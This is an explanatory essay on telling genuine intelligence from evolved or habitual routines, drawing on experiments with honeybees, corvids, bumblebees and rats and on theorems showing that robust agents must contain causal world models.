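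In *Imperfect comb construction reveals the architectural abilities of honeybees*, Smith, Napp and Petersen (2021) let bees create these problems themselves. According to the American Bee Journal, twelve colonies received wooden frames without the usual wax foundation and built comb on 23 of them over 19 days. The researchers photographed the combs and measured the cells with software. Regular worker cells averaged 25.7 mm² in area, and regular drone cells 37.5 mm². Near the joins, the bees built the same intermediate cells and pairs of irregular cells as in the comparison of bees and wasps, often with a five-sided cell next to a seven-sided one. They also tilted the cells gradually.

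To judge the quality of the joins, the researchers wrote two mathematical models. One placed only ideal cells and considered only the immediate surroundings. The other searched for the best way to fill the whole gap, using deformed cells where necessary. The bees' joins were about as good as the second model's. Smith and colleagues conclude that workers anticipate the difficulty, and call the bees architects rather than automatons.

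But a result can be as good as one found by a global search even if no animal made such a search. Gallo and Chittka (2021), in *Stigmergy versus behavioral flexibility and planning in honeybee comb construction*, point out that most of the irregular cells lie within 15 to 20 mm of a join, which is less than the distance a bee spans with her feet, so she could feel both sides at once. They also offer a simpler account of the intermediate cells. If three walls of a cell already belong to worker cells, and a bee adds three walls of drone length, the cell will be intermediate in size. In Smith and colleagues' combs, the walls average 3.2 mm in worker cells and 3.8 mm in drone cells. A hexagon with three walls of each length has an area of about 32 mm², almost exactly halfway between the areas of the two kinds of cell.

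In stigmergy, builders coordinate through the unfinished work, because each new piece changes what the next builder does. Gallo, Bridges and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sub-cell scale features govern the placement of new cells by honeybees* by giving bees wax with artificial hollows like the clefts between half-built cells. The bees lined up new cells with the hollows, so a false cue was enough to determine where they built.

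In October 2026, the same team (Gallo, Bridges and colleagues) asked in *Honeybee comb geometry emerges from local redistribution of angular space* whether bees have an inborn rule for making the 120° corners found throughout a regular comb. They proposed instead that bees divide the available angle equally between the cells that meet at a point. Three cells around a full circle would get 120° each, and two cells against a straight wall would get 90° each. In three English colonies, they welded wax barriers onto the starting sheets and measured the larger of the two corners where a cell wall met the barrier. It averaged 95° in 73 measurements, with a standard deviation of about 5°. Measurements at the wooden frame were much the same. When bees working on the other side wore the wax barrier away and built a third cell there, the angle rose to an average of 124°.

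Another experiment concerned the ends of the cells, which normally consist of three rhombuses. Gallo and colleagues pressed pits into both sides of a wax sheet so that each cell would be directly behind another instead of offset by half a cell. These cells had flat ends, at an average of 90.3° to the side walls, compared with 116.2° in ordinary cells nearby.

The third experiment dealt with joins like those in the 2021 study. The researchers photographed 350 cells near the line where two combs had just touched, and again after another 8 to 12 hours of building. The average variance of the angles within a cell fell by about half, from 0.036 to 0.018 square radians. The team also reports that the most irregular cells improved most, but that is weaker evidence, because an unusually bad measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing has changed. Such measurement error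 wouldn't halve the average for all the cells along the line, so the bees do seem to tidy up joins after making them.

The right angles are strong evidence against a fixed rule of 120°, because the corners against a barrier were about 25° smaller than that. Equal sharing predicted the right angles. The experiments show that local adjustment can produce much of what Smith and colleagues attributed to foresight. They don't rule out planning, since a bee that understood the problem might build the same right angles, and the researchers leave open whether bees plan the larger layout of the comb.

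Two findings leave that possibility open. *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?* (Gallo and Chittka, 2018) revisits experiments by the Swiss naturalist François Huber, who two centuries ago put a glass screen between a growing comb and the wall the bees were building towards. The bees changed the comb's direction before it reached the glass. A rule that responds only to the edge of the wax can't easily explain this, although the bees may have come across the glass while walking about the hive. Repeating the experiment with bees that can either see or touch the screen, but not both, could settle the question.

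*Honeybees adapt to a range of comb cell sizes* (2025) describes how bees built on 3D-printed foundations with cell bases of the wrong size, which no wild bee can have met. On bases that were too small, they sometimes merged neighbouring cells. On bases up to twice the normal size, they tilted the cells, and on bases three times the normal size, they built in layers. Tilting makes a cell narrower than its base, so a bee adjusting each wall to her own body might end up with tilted cells without planning to. The experiment is good evidence of counterfactual robustness over a surprisingly wide range, but weaker evidence that bees know in advance what their changes will achieve.

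### Traps, tubes and tables

Experiments on birds go further in separating a learned cue from an understanding of how something works. In the trap-tube task, a piece of food lies in a clear horizontal tube with a hole in its floor. The food comes out at the end if the bird moves it one way and drops into a trap if the bird moves it the other way. As Tebbich, Seed and colleagues explain in *Non tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem*, an animal that succeeds may have learned a rule, such as moving the food away from the hole, or it may understand what the hole will do to the food.

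Experimenters used to test between these explanations by turning the tube over, so that the trap was above the food and harmless. They took an animal that still avoided the trap not to understand it, but an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so it has no reason to stop. Francisco Silva and colleagues reported in 2005 that adult humans often kept avoiding it too.

In 2006 Amanda Seed and colleagues replaced this control with a better one in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks*. They used tubes with two traps, only one of which would catch the food. Rooks don't use tools in the wild, so the researchers put a stick in the tube beforehand, and the bird only had to choose which end to pull. In one version, the harmless trap had a cover that the food slid across. In another, it had no bottom, and the food fell through to where the bird could reach it.

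Seven of eight rooks learned the task quickly, and all seven still succeeded when the harmless trap was replaced with the other harmless kind. They could have done this by avoiding the trap that looked the same in both versions. The last two tests removed that trap and paired the two formerly harmless ones. In one test, stoppers blocked the ends of the tube, so the food had to fall through the bottomless trap. In the other, the tube stood so low that food falling through was out of reach, and the bird had to slide it across the cover. A rook that preferred one kind of trap would pass one test and fail the other. Six of the seven rooks failed to transfer their solution to these tests, and one female passed both.

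A rule about the trap's appearance explains the six birds' results better than an understanding of falling objects does. The female's result is harder to interpret. If a guessing bird had a 5% chance of passing either test, it would pass both 0.25% of the time, and the chance that at least one of seven guessing birds would pass both is about 1.7%. Luck is therefore unlikely, but she is one bird out of seven, and she could also have learned a more abstract rule. Seed and colleagues call her result suggestive, which seems about right.

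Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Do New Caledonian crows solve physical problems through causal reasoning?*, tested six New Caledonian crows, a species that makes and uses tools in the wild. Three of them solved a tube with two traps, and they kept avoiding the working trap when the researchers removed the incidental features that had accompanied success. But these three failed when the tube had two holes and only one had a base. Food would fall within reach through the other hole, yet the crows hadn't switched from attending to holes to attending to bases.

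The researchers then gave the crows a trap-table, a flat surface on which a crow had to choose between pulling food past a hole and pulling it along an unbroken stretch. The table looks quite different from a tube, but food falls into the hole for the same reason. The three successful crows solved it. Gema Martin-Ordas and colleagues had tested great apes in 2008 and found no sign that they carried what they learned from one task to the other. Taylor and colleagues argue that the crows reasoned about causes and saw that the two problems were alike.

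The transfer favours this over a memory of what the tube looked like. But the rule "don't move food towards a hole" also works on both pieces of apparatus, and the crows' failure with the bottomless hole suggests that they were following something like it. The three may also have been the best learners of the six. The team later reported further data against that possibility, and against the idea that the birds had only matched the spatial layout of the two tasks. Three birds still seem too few to credit the species with an understanding of falling.

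In other experiments, crows coped with some changes to the apparatus but not others. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014), food floated out of reach in a tube of water, and crows could raise it by dropping in objects. They preferred a tube of water to one of sand, objects that sank to objects that floated, and solid objects to hollow ones. They failed when they had to take account of the tube's width, and when objects dropped into one arm of a U-shaped apparatus raised the food in the other through a hidden connection. The failure with the U-shaped apparatus is evidence against the idea that crows just repeat whatever brings food closer, because the right choice did bring it closer. In string-pulling tasks, however, crows of the same species struggled when they couldn't watch the food approach, and they failed when two strings crossed, much as the raccoons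 with the old routine would fail with crossed cords.

Crows also seem poor at turning an observation into an action. National Geographic's *Intelligent crows flunk causality test but babies pass* describes a 2014 experiment in which the subjects could see that an event produced a reward and then had to cause that event themselves. Two-year-old children did so, but the crows didn't. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* adds that crows which spontaneously drop stones onto a platform to release food ignore the stones' weight. A crow may first push in an object to extend its reach, then accidentally release the food by letting go when the object proves too short. The first success in such a task can therefore look like insight when it isn't.

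### Bumblebees that took a shorter route

Animals can also succeed by copying, without working anything out. *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (Loukola, Perry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which bumblebees had to move a small ball to a target to get sugar water, a task that selection can't have supplied directly. Some bees watched a live or model bee do it. Others saw a "ghost" demonstration, in which a hidden magnet moved the ball, and a control group saw no demonstration. Bees that had watched a live or model demonstrator learned best. The ghost group saw the ball, the target and the reward but no bee, so the sight of a moving ball can't account for all the improvement.

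Another comparison used three balls at different distances. The Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017) reports that demonstrators always moved the farthest ball, while their observers tended to choose the closest, even if it was a different colour. Bees in the earlier experiment also pulled the ball backwards after watching a model push it forwards. Bees that copied exactly would have chosen the farthest ball and pushed instead of pulling, so these results are strong evidence against exact copying.

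They count much less against a simpler kind of learning. An observer bee might learn only that a ball at the target brings sugar, then start from the target and use the first ball it reaches. It would save effort without comparing the routes. Dave Goulson, a bumblebee researcher at the University of Sussex, also noted in Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal* that bees already drag nest material around while walking backwards. The bees may therefore have evolved the movement through selection and learned a new use for it. That is still intelligence in the working sense, since the bees found a different way to the sugar from the one they had watched, but it needn't involve prediction. A useful follow-up would be to block the nearest ball's path in plain view and record which ball the bee touches first.

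Later work from the same laboratory found a task that no untrained bee solved alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) describe a box that bees could open only in two steps, with no reward after the first. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step, but some bees that watched those demonstrators learned the whole sequence without that reward. For this problem, people supplied the solution and the untrained bees learned it from trained ones.

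### When the reward turns bad

Outcome devaluation changes how much the animal values the result, rather than changing the obstacle or the apparatus as the experiments above do. It is the cleanest test of whether an animal acts because of what it expects to get. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, makes the food unpleasant to it somewhere else, and then gives it the lever again without any food. If the rat presses less, it must be using two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

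The test must be run without food so that nothing that happens during it can teach the rat that pressing has become a bad idea. With food present, a rat could press, taste the nasty pellet and gradually stop, as one of Dennett's Skinnerian creatures would. If past rewards had merely strengthened a tendency to press whenever the lever was there, making the food unpleasant afterwards would not weaken that tendency. The design can therefore separate prediction from trial and error, which the example of the mouse on the ice could not.

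Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Each rat received one kind of pellet for pressing a lever and another kind regardless of what it did. The experimenters then used lithium chloride to make some rats ill after they ate the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free ones. Both groups learned to dislike a food they knew from the same box. When tested without food, the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed less. General sickness or a dislike of the box would have affected both groups, so the difference favours the view that the rats knew what pressing was for.

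They still pressed to some extent, so habit and expectation might both have contributed. Adams explored this in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982). Rats that had earned 100 pellets before being put off the food pressed less in the test. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that had not been put off the food, even though they too now rejected the pellets. With more training, pressing seemed to have changed from something done for its result into something set off by the lever.

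If that is right, whether a rat's lever-pressing is intelligent depends on how long the rat has been doing it. Adams's result became the standard account of how habits form, but later experiments have made it look much less general.

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. They trained each rat on two actions with different rewards and devalued only one of the rewards, so each rat served as its own control. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats trained at length with two actions and two foods remained sensitive to devaluation, while rats trained with only one action did not. Dickinson and colleagues had found in 1983 that rats became insensitive more readily when a press was rewarded only after some time had passed than when the reward depended on the number of presses.

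Attempts to show the effect of long training in people have been less successful. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it, including an attempt to repeat an earlier success. A 2022 study across several laboratories, led by Eva Pool, also found no clear overall effect of training length. These results suggest that the number of repetitions is a poor guide to whether a habit has formed. They don't show that humans lack habits, because people in a laboratory may be too aware of being tested, or a few days of pressing buttons may be too little training.

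An unchanged rate of pressing is also easier to misread than a reduced one. Suppose an experiment would detect a difference in 80% of cases if rats were pressing because they expected food, and would find one by chance in 5% of cases if they were pressing out of habit. Finding a difference would then favour expectation by 16 to 1, while finding none would favour habit by just under 5 to 1 (0.95 to 0.20). With fewer rats, the second ratio would be smaller still, so supporting the claim that training has turned an action into a habit takes a larger sample than supporting the claim that it hasn't.

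In 1991, Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found a limit even to positive results. Rats that fell ill once after eating the food didn't press less until they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. They evidently knew that pressing produced the food, but they couldn't work out from the illness alone that they would now dislike it. This is close to Dennett's guess that simple predictors rank their options by flashes of liking and disgust. A rat with this kind of world model can choose sensibly between known actions, but the test doesn't require it to invent a new one.

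### Morgan's canon

Devaluation works so well because the rival explanations predict different things. When they predict the same thing, as with some of the bees and crows, researchers often appeal to Morgan's canon, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under this rule, we shouldn't explain an action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by one lower on the psychological scale.

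Morgan had good reasons to be cautious about inferring understanding from skilled behaviour. His terrier Tony could open a garden gate by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched him discover the trick by accident and take about three weeks to perfect it. A visitor who saw only the finished performance might have thought that Tony understood latches. Morgan's evidence against this was his record of the clumsy early attempts, so he could have drawn the same conclusion without his canon.

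Morgan denied that a simple explanation was more likely to be true, though people often treat his canon as a rule of simplicity. He saw that the simplest explanation of a clever dog's behaviour might well be that it thinks as we do, and de Waal makes the same point about chimpanzees. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't forbid appeals to higher faculties in an animal that has independently shown them. Rats that pass a devaluation test would qualify, at least for the ability to predict the result of a familiar action.

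The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argued in 2008 that researchers should drop the canon. If the evidence doesn't distinguish two explanations, he thinks we should say so rather than accept the lower one. The canon guards against overestimating animals but encourages underestimating them, and nobody has shown that overestimating is more common or does more harm. For example, books repeated a low estimate of the *Sphex* wasp's abilities for half a century with little checking, although contrary evidence was already in print.

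Treating the canon as a starting assumption, like the prior odds in Bayes' theorem, can be reasonable if there is evidence for it, such as how often apparent cleverness in related animals has turned out to depend on a simple cue. But enough evidence should override prior odds, whereas Morgan said to prefer the lower explanation for as long as it remains possible. It nearly always does, because a critic can keep adding cues. If a crow passes five different tests and the critic then supplies a separate learned rule for each, the rules are all simple, but they didn't predict any of the results. An account that predicted all five in advance deserves more credit, even if it involves reasoning.

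The same standard can favour the lower explanation. Gallo and colleagues call equal sharing of space a "more parsimonious explanation" of the honeycomb than an aim of maximising efficiency. Their stronger argument is that equal sharing predicted right angles against a barrier before anyone had measured them.

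## What passing or failing proves

Passing a perturbation test is evidence of intelligence only if an intelligent animal would be more likely to pass than one whose behaviour was shaped by selection alone. Failures are no easier to interpret, because an intelligent animal can fail for reasons that have little to do with its intelligence.

### Robustness that selection supplies

In 2003, the philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguished detection systems from robust tracking. In a detection system, one signal triggers one response. A cockroach, for example, runs from a toad when it feels the gust of air from the toad's striking head. In robust tracking, an animal follows something important through many cues, so it can still be right when one of them is missing or false. Reed warblers do this when they use several cues, including egg size, to tell whether a cuckoo has laid an egg in their nest.

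A bird that follows the majority of five independent cues, each right 80% of the time, will be right about 94% of the time. If an experimenter makes one of the cues always misleading, the bird will still be right about 82% of the time, while a bird that relied on that cue alone would fall from 80% to zero. An experimenter who altered the cues one at a time might conclude that the first bird understood what it was looking for, when it only used more cues.

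Sterelny separates how robustly an animal tracks something from how many things it can do with the information. A warbler might use a dozen cues to track cuckoo eggs and only ever respond by throwing the egg out or abandoning the nest. Information that can guide many actions because it isn't tied to particular ones is closer to what we ordinarily call a belief, but robust tracking doesn't require that kind of information.

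Selection can also make the response itself flexible. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Adaptive plasticity*, considers an organism whose environment can be in several states, where the right choice for one state is wrong for another and the difference affects survival and reproduction. Some water fleas, for example, grow defensive spines when they smell predators. Suppose that 20% of ponds contain predators, and that spines gain a flea six offspring in those ponds and lose it two in the others. Always growing spines would then be slightly worse on average than never growing them. If the fleas smell predators in a fraction h of the dangerous ponds and, mistakenly, in a fraction f of the safe ones, following the smell is better than never growing spines when

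0.2 × 6 × h > 0.8 × 2 × f, which means h/f > 4/3.

With h = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a flea that follows the smell gains 0.76 offspring on average. With h = 0.6 and f = 0.5, it loses 0.08, even though the smell still carries some information. If only 1% of ponds had predators, following even the better cue would do more harm than good. Growing and running the sense organ also takes resources. Godfrey-Smith's next chapter, *The signal detection model*, accounts for this and considers which available cues an organism should use. Selection therefore favours flexible responses where conditions vary often enough, mistakes are harmful enough, and detecting a reliable cue doesn't take too many resources.

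Even bacteria have this kind of flexibility. Lyon reports in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* that microbiologists use the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are, but warns that the number isn't always a good guide to how complex its behaviour is. A variable environment doesn't show that an animal learns, either. Dridi and Lehmann point out in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* that in earlier models, learning and inborn flexibility evolved under very similar conditions.

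Passing a test under conditions from the species' selection history is weak evidence of intelligence. If an animal that works things out would pass 95% of the time and one with good inborn tracking would pass 90% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favour of intelligence. Ten independent passes would still favour intelligence by less than 2 to 1.

*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* defends a more generous view. If several distantly related lineages have evolved the same abilities in the same sort of environment, that is some reason to expect the abilities in another lineage that evolved in that sort of environment, even if experiments on that lineage couldn't decide the matter. This seems right, but it depends on the abilities having been properly established in the other lineages. The argument also raises the prior odds that the new lineage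 has the abilities without making a pass more informative.

### A table that can hold a conversation

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case of ready-made responses in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that takes part in typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have written one sensible reply to everything a questioner could type first, then one to everything the questioner could type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine finds the stored conversation that matches what both sides have typed so far and prints the next reply.

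The machine would reply sensibly whatever anyone typed, so it is robust over its whole range. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He also extends the idea to a robot. If senses can distinguish only finitely many patterns in a given time, a table could in principle cover everything the robot might see or hear. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism, so two systems might behave alike in every possible situation even though only one was intelligent.

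Block answers the objection that the table is too large to exist by arguing that the machine needs only to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Even if the questioner had only 10 choices at each of 100 steps, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries for the last step alone. Block considers a more realistic estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

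The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that point but thinks it makes little practical difference. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, estimates that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, and uses 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. English carries about one bit per letter, so the number of possible conversations passes 10²⁰⁰ after about 670 letters, or less than a minute of speech. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounts for the time signals need to cross such a large store, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds.

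The smaller table of 10¹⁰⁰ entries would fit within the limit of 10¹²⁰ bits, but nobody could build it in practice. At one bit per entry and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, it would fill a ball about 20 times as wide as the universe is in Shieber's calculation. Selection couldn't have supplied the entries either. If 10³⁰ organisms had each met a new situation every second for 4.5 billion years, they would have met only about 10⁴⁷ situations.

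Shieber shows that a judge can test a random sample of conversations instead of all of them. Suppose a system replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of 1,000 conversations chosen at random from all possible ones. If it could handle fewer than half of all conversations, the chance of that result would be at most about 1 in 10²⁷. Together with the limit on storage, this makes pure memorisation an extremely implausible explanation for success across a very wide range of conversations.

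This argument does not rule out small tables. Ten steps with two choices each require only 1,024 entries, and a long-lived lineage could have met all of those situations many times. Most animal experiments offer even fewer combinations, so stored responses could explain a pass without an implausibly large table. The argument also rules out only a complete table. Block suggests that a smaller table and a bag of conversational tricks might do about as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and misunderstand each other. Nobody has shown that such a mixture would work, but an evolved animal is much more likely to have a limited stock of responses and some general rules than a complete table.

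In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) objects to dismissing even the complete table. He supposes that researchers write a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could convert it into a table that gives the same replies, without anyone having to think of each one. He regards the table as a faster version of the program and sees no reason to deny it whatever intelligence the program had. He may be right about intelligence in some broader sense. In the working sense, the table has no intelligence because it contains a ready response to everything, though the program it was made from might well have had some.

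### Recovering a model from behaviour

A system that copes with enough changes must contain a good deal of information about the world. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a precise version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They measure performance by regret, meaning how much worse a policy does on average than the best possible policy. If an agent has low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment, an outsider can recover an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's policies. A causal model includes what would happen if somebody intervened, as well as which things tend to occur together.

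The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose someone decides each morning, without looking outside, whether to take an umbrella. A day counts as a success if they take it and it rains, or leave it and it stays dry. It naturally rains on 20% of days. An experimenter who controls the weather announces that she will make it rain with probability λ and otherwise leave the weather alone. The ideal decision-maker starts taking the umbrella when the total chance of rain reaches 50%, at λ = 0.375. An outsider who knows what counts as success, but not how often it rains, can use this switching point to find the natural chance of rain, r:

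λ + (1 − λ)r = 0.5, so r = (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2.

The same method can reveal causes. Because low air pressure brings rain, the switching point moves if the experimenter also announces that she will lower the pressure, but not if she announces only that she will push down the barometer's needle. With enough switching points, the outsider can work out which variables affect success and how strongly.

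A decision-maker with some regret will switch a little too early or too late, so the recovered model will be less accurate. If the umbrella-carrier's success rate can fall up to 5 percentage points short of the best possible, the outsider's estimate of r can be anywhere from about 16% to 24%. Richens and Everitt show that when regret is small, the largest possible error in the model grows in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

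The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment on which its success depends, just as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. It also assumes that some change would alter the best decision and that the outsider knows what counts as success. It requires the agent's policy for every mixture of a broad class of changes, such as fixing a variable or shifting it by a set amount, and the agent must in effect be told which change has occurred. Under these conditions, the theorem holds for almost all environments, except where several quantities happen to balance exactly. No animal has taken that many tests, and passing a few doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions.

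### Long goals, short goals and memory

A second result allows the agent's decisions to affect its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to achieve many different goals, including long sequences of sub-goals, in one environment whose rules don't change. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see its whole state and eventually get from any state to any other. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and the permitted failure rate δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

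To extract the model, the researchers offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose a robot has a button that sometimes lights a lamp. It can aim for the lamp to light at most k times in 100 presses, or more than k times, and it has to commit itself to one of these before it starts. If it changes its choice when k reaches about 30, the button probably works about 30% of the time. For a transition with true probability P, and goals of up to n steps, the error in the estimate is at most

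√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.5 and the failure rate δ is 0.1, goals of 201 steps guarantee an error of at most about 0.05. With a failure rate of 0.9, the same guarantee requires goals of 1,801 steps. Even an unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it can manage many kinds of sufficiently long goals.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, its policy puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. For example, an agent that wants a lamp lit at once will press the better of two buttons whether they work 90% and 20% of the time or 30% and 20%, so its choice doesn't reveal how often either one works. An animal could therefore have many excellent reflexes without having a model of these probabilities. The theorem doesn't apply to a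 digger wasp either, because the long sequence of steps she completes is always much the same.

In both proofs, the outsider gives the agent a known task or a known change and observes what it does. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) removes the label that identifies the environment, so the agent knows its goal but has to infer from experience which environment it is in. The paper proves that if two environments require different actions at the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents in each when it gets there. If the memory also contains enough information to judge the value of certain simple test goals, an outsider can use it to work out roughly what each action would do next.

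The experiment used a simulated corridor that ended in a fork. The agent was told which arm to reach, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls were swapped without notice. Guessing would succeed half the time. Agents without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because they often dithered at the fork until time ran out. Agents that could see their last few moves succeeded 88% of the time, and two kinds of agent with longer-lasting memory succeeded 75% and 78% of the time.

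Yamin and colleagues then tried to tell from each agent's internal state which controls it had. On the first visit to the fork they did no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor indicated which controls the agent had. Once an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, they were right at least 97% of the time, but for agents without memory they were still at chance. The agents' success rates are harder to interpret. One agent that had the longer-lasting memory and was also told which controls it had still succeeded only 78% of the time, so missing information can't be the whole reason such agents fell short of 100%.

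### Where the information came from

The proofs in these papers show that a model can be extracted from any sufficiently robust agent. They don't show that the agent learned the model or thinks with it, as the papers' titles might suggest. Richens and colleagues state that their result holds however the agent was trained and whatever its internal design. Suppose a programmer worked out the best action for every goal and situation in a small environment and stored the answers in a table. The same procedure would extract the same model from the table, although the table had learned nothing and compared no alternatives.

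Selection can also put the information there. In the invented ponds, the best flea grows spines whenever the smell is at least 4/3 times as likely in a dangerous pond as in a safe one. A biologist who measured that threshold, and knew how much spines help or hurt in each kind of pond, could calculate that predators lived in 20% of the ancestral ponds. No flea ever estimated how common predators were, but the flea's response contains accurate information about it because fleas with other thresholds left fewer offspring.

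The theorems show that some systems must contain a world model, but not that those systems use it to choose their actions. The information might be spread through thousands of separate responses in a form that only an outsider with the right algorithm could put together. Only evidence from inside the system can show whether the system uses it.

The theorems are more useful when combined with the selection history. If an animal does well across many conditions its ancestors never met, it must have information about what works there. Selection could have supplied that information only by accident or through a rule that extends further than it needed to, so individual learning or reasoning becomes the more probable source. But a general inborn rule can extend surprisingly far. An insect that keeps a straight course by the sun will do so in a car park as well as in a meadow.

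### Why intelligent systems fail

A person who knows how to multiply may get the product of two six-digit numbers wrong in their head but right with pencil and paper. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone's knowledge would enable them to do, from performance, which is what they actually do on a given occasion. Block makes a similar distinction between a capacity and a disposition. Someone who is paralysed, or who thinks it unwise to look clever, may have the capacity to answer well without being disposed to do so.

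Poor perception is often the simplest explanation of a failure. An animal may not see the colour that marks the right door, or may look in the wrong place. It may also lack motivation, so a well-fed raccoon that ignores a food bin may still understand how the handles work. Or the animal may have had no chance to learn of a change, like the mouse when the experimenter moved the cheese without any sign.

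People also fail outside the conditions that selection and experience prepared them for. A pilot flying in cloud can't feel the difference between level flight and a long, steady turn, because the balance organs of the inner ear stop registering a turn that continues at a constant rate. Pilots who trust the feeling may spiral into the ground. Nobody concludes from this that pilots lack intelligence, and people got round the problem by building instruments and training pilots to trust them. Knowing about a change doesn't always prevent mistakes. Visitors to London step off the kerb looking the wrong way even though they know the British drive on the left.

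Controls can make a failure much more informative. Suppose that, without them, a raccoon able to work out the crossed cords would pass 60% of the time and one with only the old routine 10% of the time. A failure then favours the routine by just over 2 to 1 (0.9 to 0.4). The experimenter could first check that the raccoon can see the cords, can pull both handles and wants the food. If a raccoon that passed these checks and could work out the cords would succeed 95% of the time, a failure would favour the routine by 18 to 1 (0.9 to 0.05). She could also give the raccoon an ordinary bin straight afterwards. If it didn't bother to open that one either, she could infer very little from its failure at the crossed cords.

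The kind of mistake also matters. A raccoon that pulls the nearer handle every time is behaving as we would expect if it were following the old routine, whereas one that wanders off could be frightened, full or confused. But even a predictable mistake may come from a strong habit in an animal that knows better, as with the visitor to London.

Neither explanation predicts a failure inside the selection history, since an evolved routine and an intelligent animal should both succeed there. The animal may be ill, or the apparatus may be faulty. The experimenter may also have misjudged which conditions the animal's ancestors faced, in which case the test was outside the selection history.

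The inferences below assume that the experimenter named the outcome in advance and excluded simple cues. "Outside" means outside both the individual's earlier experience and its selection history.

| Result | Conditions | What one may infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Inside the selection history | The system is robust to this change | Whether it used a ready response or worked one out |
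| Pass at the first attempt | Outside | Strong evidence of intelligence, if the old routine would usually fail | Luck, a general inborn rule, and whether the system predicted the result |
| Pass after practice | Outside | The system adapted within its lifetime, which is intelligence in the working sense if no inborn rule supplied the new response | Whether it predicted anything or only repeated what had worked |
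| Fail | Inside the selection history | Little about intelligence; illness, low motivation, a faulty test or a wrong list of past conditions is likely | Both explanations |
| Fail by repeating the old response | Outside | Good evidence that a routine or habit controls this behaviour, if the system could detect the change and wanted the outcome | Whether it knew better, and whether it is intelligent at other tasks |
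| Fail in some other way | Outside | Very little, until controls exclude poor perception, low motivation and too little time to learn | Both explanations |

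## Evidence from inside the system and from its past

A raccoon that opens the bin with crossed cords on its first attempt may still be following an inborn rule that happens to cover crossed cords. More tests of its behaviour would reduce this doubt. Researchers can also study how the animal produces its response, or find out which abilities it had before the test.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour alone isn't enough to judge whether a system is an agent. One reason it gives is that behaviour can hide an ability. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and a brain doesn't lose its capacity to act when the body can't carry out its instructions. These examples show only that too little behaviour can mislead, since a long enough series of hands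 would reveal the better player. The paper's stronger point is that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as Block's conversation machine also illustrates.

They propose sorting systems into three classes by how they turn input into output. A Class I system responds only to its current input, as in a simple reflex. A Class II system also keeps a trace of the past, so the same input can lead to different outputs, but its rule for combining past and present stays the same. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's earlier responses:

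R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] + noise

T(t + 1) = G(T(t), R(t))

Here I is the input, R is the response, T is the rule that turns the input into the response, and G describes how each response changes T. If T never changes, the system belongs to a lower class.

The paper demonstrates the classes on three simulated electrical devices. A thermostatic switch simply followed its input. A memristor, whose resistance depends on the voltage previously applied to it, responded differently according to its recent past but kept repeating the same cycle. A modified memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity drifted from its earlier cycle.

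Kagan and colleagues hold that belonging to Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient, so the measure can only rule agency out. The modified memristor is in Class III, but it adjusts its sensitivity much as an eye adapts to the dark, without learning anything.

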